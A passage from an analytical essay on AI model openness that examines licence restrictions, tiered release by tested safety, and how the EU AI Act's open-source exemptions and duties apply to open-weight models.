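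Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, by Constantin's account of Moonshot's figures. The new model therefore gives attackers little that they couldn't already download, though it is a very large step up from what Moonshot had released in July. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the unfiltered version's score, because otherwise nobody could tell how little the filtering did. But it did not release the training datasets for Kimi K3, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. If it also withholds the new model's datasets, outsiders can measure the model's skills but can't see what Moonshot took out or missed.

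### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers try to prevent misuse through the licence. BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, has an OpenRAIL licence, which restricts what people may do with it. GPT-J, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, has the ordinary Apache 2.0 software licence, which has no such restrictions. White and colleagues count GPT-J as open and BLOOM only as "source-available", although an earlier scale of openness counted both as open. Under the MOF, a release with acceptable use terms gets no class.

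The Open Source Initiative's summary of Haddad's Paris talk lists acceptable use policies under "diverse restrictions", so he may have objected to the policies themselves or only to their variety. He is clearer in his definition of an open source AI model, which anyone must be allowed to use without restriction.

There is a reasonable case for licence restrictions. Most users are not criminals, and a company with a reputation to protect and a legal department will usually avoid uses the licence forbids. If it doesn't, the developer has grounds to sue. A hosting site can also cite the licence when it removes a version adapted for abuse. Kapoor and colleagues think such takedowns are feasible for models adapted to make sexual images of people, even though it is too late to withdraw the general image models they are based on.

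The usual reply is that restrictions are hard to enforce and malicious users ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this. Restrictions also burden honest users, who have to work out whether their plans are allowed.

The reply is right about determined attackers, so the MOF loses little protection against them by requiring unrestricted licences. But the rule also denies a class to some useful releases. Kapoor and colleagues cite BLOOM as one of the few projects that prioritised sharing materials such as training data and checkpoints, and an auditor could learn far more from it than from a typical Class III model. Yet BLOOM gets no class. Kimi K3 would presumably get none either, since its weights came with a restrictive licence, according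 to the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Haddad and his co-authors already distinguish completeness from openness, so they could rate BLOOM as fairly complete but not open. At present, only the component list in the Model Openness Tool would show this, because it marks items released under unsuitable licences.

### Releasing according to tested safety

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment before release. Developers would publish weights only if there was credible evidence that they could control the risks. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, much as researchers apply for access to medical databases.

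They mainly object that each developer now decides alone. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run extra safety tests. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A tiered scheme would need developers in several countries to accept the same thresholds, which don't exist yet. If one developer ignored them, it could make a dangerous model available to everyone.

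The standard of proof is also a problem. If "credible evidence" means that safeguards must survive a capable attacker, the results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that few powerful models could pass. If it means only that a release adds little to what is already available, the scheme again depends on marginal risk, measured against a moving baseline. The second reading is more workable, provided that someone also tracks the total rise in risk over many releases.

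Tiered release could include much of what Haddad wants. A developer could release the imaginary Tern, a small model with no dangerous skills, with its weights, data, code and checkpoints under free licences, as he recommends. For a more dangerous model, the developer could still publish the model card, the data card, the test results and much of the code, and offer the weights to verified researchers. That would address his complaint about developers who call a model open while hiding how they made it. But the model would not qualify for any class under the MOF, because every class requires the final weights under an open licence.

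Tiered release conflicts mainly with Haddad's demand that anyone be free to use, change and share a model without restriction. It would have to restrict those freedoms for the most capable models. It would also require tests for dangerous abilities, which the MOF leaves to the developer's choice, and the results would have to be available before the weights are released.

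## Does the EU AI Act reward the openness Haddad asks for?

White and colleagues list regulation among the benefits of the MOF, saying only that openness makes models "more amenable to oversight and governance". This is plausible, since a regulator can study a public dataset without asking the developer for it. The EU AI Act frees developers of open models from some of its duties, but a developer who publishes weights with basic instructions gets the same relief as one who also publishes the training data and code.

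Haddad has said little about regulation. In a 2024 interview with Batakji, he called the first batch of AI rules "subpar due to poorly informed regulators" and described regulation as "evolving, and not a destination". He also spoke of a risk-based "AI Act in the US". That description fits the EU's law, so he may have misspoken, or an editor may have introduced the mistake when condensing the interview. The passage is too muddled to treat as his considered view of the EU law.

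### Which duties the Act lifts

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are the products people use, and general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many systems. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed some deadlines but left the main open-source provisions in place.

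The Act gives open-source systems almost no relief. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of Article 2(12), which exempts systems with free and open-source licences from the Act. The exemption excludes high-risk systems, practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring, and systems under Article 50, such as chatbots and image generators. That leaves products like spam filters, whose developers have no duties under the Act anyway, as Osborne (2025) points out in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The high-risk rules will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but the delay helps open and closed systems alike.

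The exemption for general-purpose models is worth more. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the law in force, and a matching clause in Article 54 covers developers outside the EU. Together they lift three duties:

- keeping technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and giving it to the authorities on request
- giving information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems
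- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

The developer of an open model must still:

- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting opt-outs by rights holders
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using an official template
- cooperate with the Commission and national authorities

None of this relief applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the Omnibus left this threshold unchanged. The Commission can also designate a model below it. Osborne cites a count of 25 models above the threshold in February 2025.

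A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, who must carry out all the duties while the Commission decides. The model is compared with the best models at the time, so the argument should become easier to make for a model of a given size as the leading models improve.

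The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose penalties until August 2026, according to inno3's *Open source and AI*. The Commission can now penalise the developer of an open-weight model for lacking a copyright policy or training summary. The Article 50 duties also took effect on 2 August 2026, so an open source chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

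### What counts as an open licence

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* listed no later version as of August 2026.

To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without payment. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a new licence above a certain number of users. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and whatever others need to build it into a system.

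Charging for the model indirectly also disqualifies it. This includes offering free academic use while selling commercial licences, or providing the model only through a website that charges for access. It also includes collecting users' personal data as a condition of access, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Developers can still sell optional support.

The guidelines are more lenient than Haddad about licence terms that restrict harmful uses. They require a licence with no restrictions on use except crediting the developer and sharing on the same terms. But a later paragraph allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. The later paragraph probably prevails, because it deals with safety terms directly. Haddad's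 definition of an open source AI model allows no such terms, and neither does the MOF.

### Three ways to release Tern

Suppose the laboratory behind the imaginary Tern trains a larger version with 10²⁴ operations. The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations, and the systemic-risk threshold is 10²⁵. The laboratory is in Canada and offers the model in the EU.

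If the laboratory publishes only the weights, under a licence for non-commercial research, it gets no exemption and must prepare both sets of documents, appoint a representative in the EU, adopt a copyright policy, publish the training summary and cooperate with the authorities. If the licence instead allowed every use except, for example, helping to build weapons, and the laboratory also published the information on architecture and use, it could probably claim the exemption, although the MOF would still not assign the release a class.

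If the laboratory makes a Class III release, with the weights, architecture and basic documents under open licences, it would normally be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but not from the copyright policy, the summary or the duty to cooperate. Class III doesn't guarantee the exemption, because a release with a very short model card could qualify for the class and still lack the information on use that the Commission expects. In *Building Trust in GenAI*, a post on the LF AI & Data blog, Caldeira (2025) presents the kind of transparency the MOF measures as vital for complying with laws such as the AI Act. The framework can help a developer organise a release, but its classes have no legal force under the Act.

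A laboratory that makes a Class I release, which includes the training data, has the same obligations as it would with a Class III release. It must still publish the summary of training data that Article 53 requires, though the summary would be easier to write, since anyone could check it against the data.

If Tern had systemic risk, the laboratory would have every duty above for all three releases. It would also have to notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These additional duties continue as long as the model is on the market. They are harder to meet for open weights because the laboratory can neither monitor nor recall them. The Act's drafters did not regard transparency as a substitute for this work, which is consistent with the MOF's exclusion of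 safety testing.

The exemption also means that regulators may start with less information about how an open-weight model was trained than they would have for a closed model, even though outsiders can examine the weights. A closed model's developer must document how it trained and tested the model and keep the document ready for the authorities, but the developer of an exempt open-weight model need not write one. With a Class I release, most of the information about training would be public. White and colleagues' claim about oversight is therefore much stronger for a full release than for the minimum that the Act rewards.

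### No extra relief for publishing the data

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, open or closed, to publish a summary of the training content. Haddad's lower standard, the "open source AI model", requires roughly the same disclosure about data, so the Act doesn't reward developers for meeting that requirement. It also doesn't reward them for publishing the data itself, which his higher standard requires.

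The Commission says it keeps the summary and the copyright policy compulsory because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what data a developer used or how it complied with copyright law. Publishing the whole dataset removes this reason for requiring the summary, but not for requiring the copyright policy, because a dataset doesn't show whether the developer respected the opt-outs.

The Act can even favour a developer who withholds its data over one who publishes it. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) describes GPT-NL, a Dutch language model project that is committed to releasing its code and data but plans to charge for commercial use of the model because it needs the income to continue development. On the Commission's reading, charging disqualifies the project from the exemption, while a company that publishes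 its weights for free and keeps its data secret can qualify.

Copyright law creates a further obstacle. Two exceptions in EU law allow automated analysis of copyrighted text. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive covers scientific research by research organisations and has no opt-out. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, but lets rights holders opt out. Drabczyk and Tarkowski held eight interviews with people from European projects, most of them building open models. The Polish project PLLUM could have used the research exception, since all its partners are research institutions, but it chose the stricter Article 4 so that people could use the model commercially. SOOFI, a German project, started with Article 3 and switched to Article 4 for a similar reason.

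To claim the AI Act's exemption, a developer has to permit commercial use, and these projects feared they would lose the research exception if they did. Eight interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, and not every project reacted the same way. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium that has promised to publish its models, software and data, still relies on Article 3. It finds the law least clear on keeping and sharing the data, which matters most for Haddad's higher standard. Because sharing rules differ between countries, research teams each process the same kind of web data separately.

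Pleias, a French company, avoids most of this by training only on openly licensed text, which it can publish. It accepts that its models may be less capable than proprietary ones as a result. Full openness is therefore possible under EU law, but the developer may have to give up a lot of useful data.

### Does the exemption encourage openwashing?

Before the Act was final, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) that the exemption would make the "open source" label more valuable and give companies a reason to weaken its meaning. If the licence were the only test, a company could release its weights, the hardest part of a model to understand, under an open licence and keep everything else secret. They compared this with fair trade coffee, where large companies adopted the label and diluted its standards.

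They also examined 40 text generators whose makers called them open. They rated 14 features of each, including training data, code, documentation and licence, as open, partly open or closed. A few, such as OLMo Instruct and BloomZ, came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third shared the weights and little else. Meta and Mistral were among the companies with models near the bottom.

The Commission's guidelines, published a year later, dealt with part of the problem. A company can no longer expect relief for a model with a research-only licence or a cap on users, and it must explain how to use the model. Companies also can't choose their own format for the training summary, because the Commission published an official template on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. But the central loophole remains, because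 a company can still qualify with open weights, a description of the architecture and some instructions, without releasing any training data or code.

Like the MOF, the Act can exclude a model because of its licence, even if the model is unusually open in other ways. According to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, the licence on the weights of BloomZ, the chat version of BLOOM, forbids people to generate any content without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Because this restriction applies to every use, it would be hard to defend as a narrow safety term, so BloomZ might not qualify under the Act.

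Still, the incentive to openwash is probably weaker than Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared. The exemption saves developers some paperwork and saves those outside the EU the cost of a representative, but it doesn't apply to the largest models. Osborne lists Mistral Large 2 among those above the systemic-risk threshold, so Mistral would gain nothing under the Act by calling it open source.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse want the law to encourage developers to disclose their data. The main objection is that hardly any developers would qualify for the exemption if it required full disclosure. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's own survey found only a few models that came close. EuroProspects reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. EuroProspects mistakenly treats this gap as a failure to meet the Act's definition of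 open source, which doesn't require developers to disclose their data. The figures do suggest how many developers would lose the exemption if it did.

Some developers can't comply because their data contains personal information or copyrighted work. In the forum discussion *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, an Open Source Initiative policy officer who says he created the Act's exemption recalls that the same problems, including data protection, kept coming up in debates about training data. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI town hall presentation* describes a compromise in which developers share whatever data they legally and technically can.

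This objection is a good reason not to make full data release a condition of the existing exemption, but it doesn't rule out additional relief for developers who go further. The Commission could, for example, accept a published dataset with a good data card in place of the training summary, though lawmakers would probably have to amend Article 53 first. That would save developers little work, and few would publish their data for that reason alone. Drabczyk and Tarkowski propose a legal right to share data for scientific research, and protection from some copyright claims for researchers who act in good faith. Those changes would probably do more to help developers meet Haddad's higher standard, because they would reduce the legal risk of publishing the data. But a right limited to research would not allow the unrestricted use he asks for.
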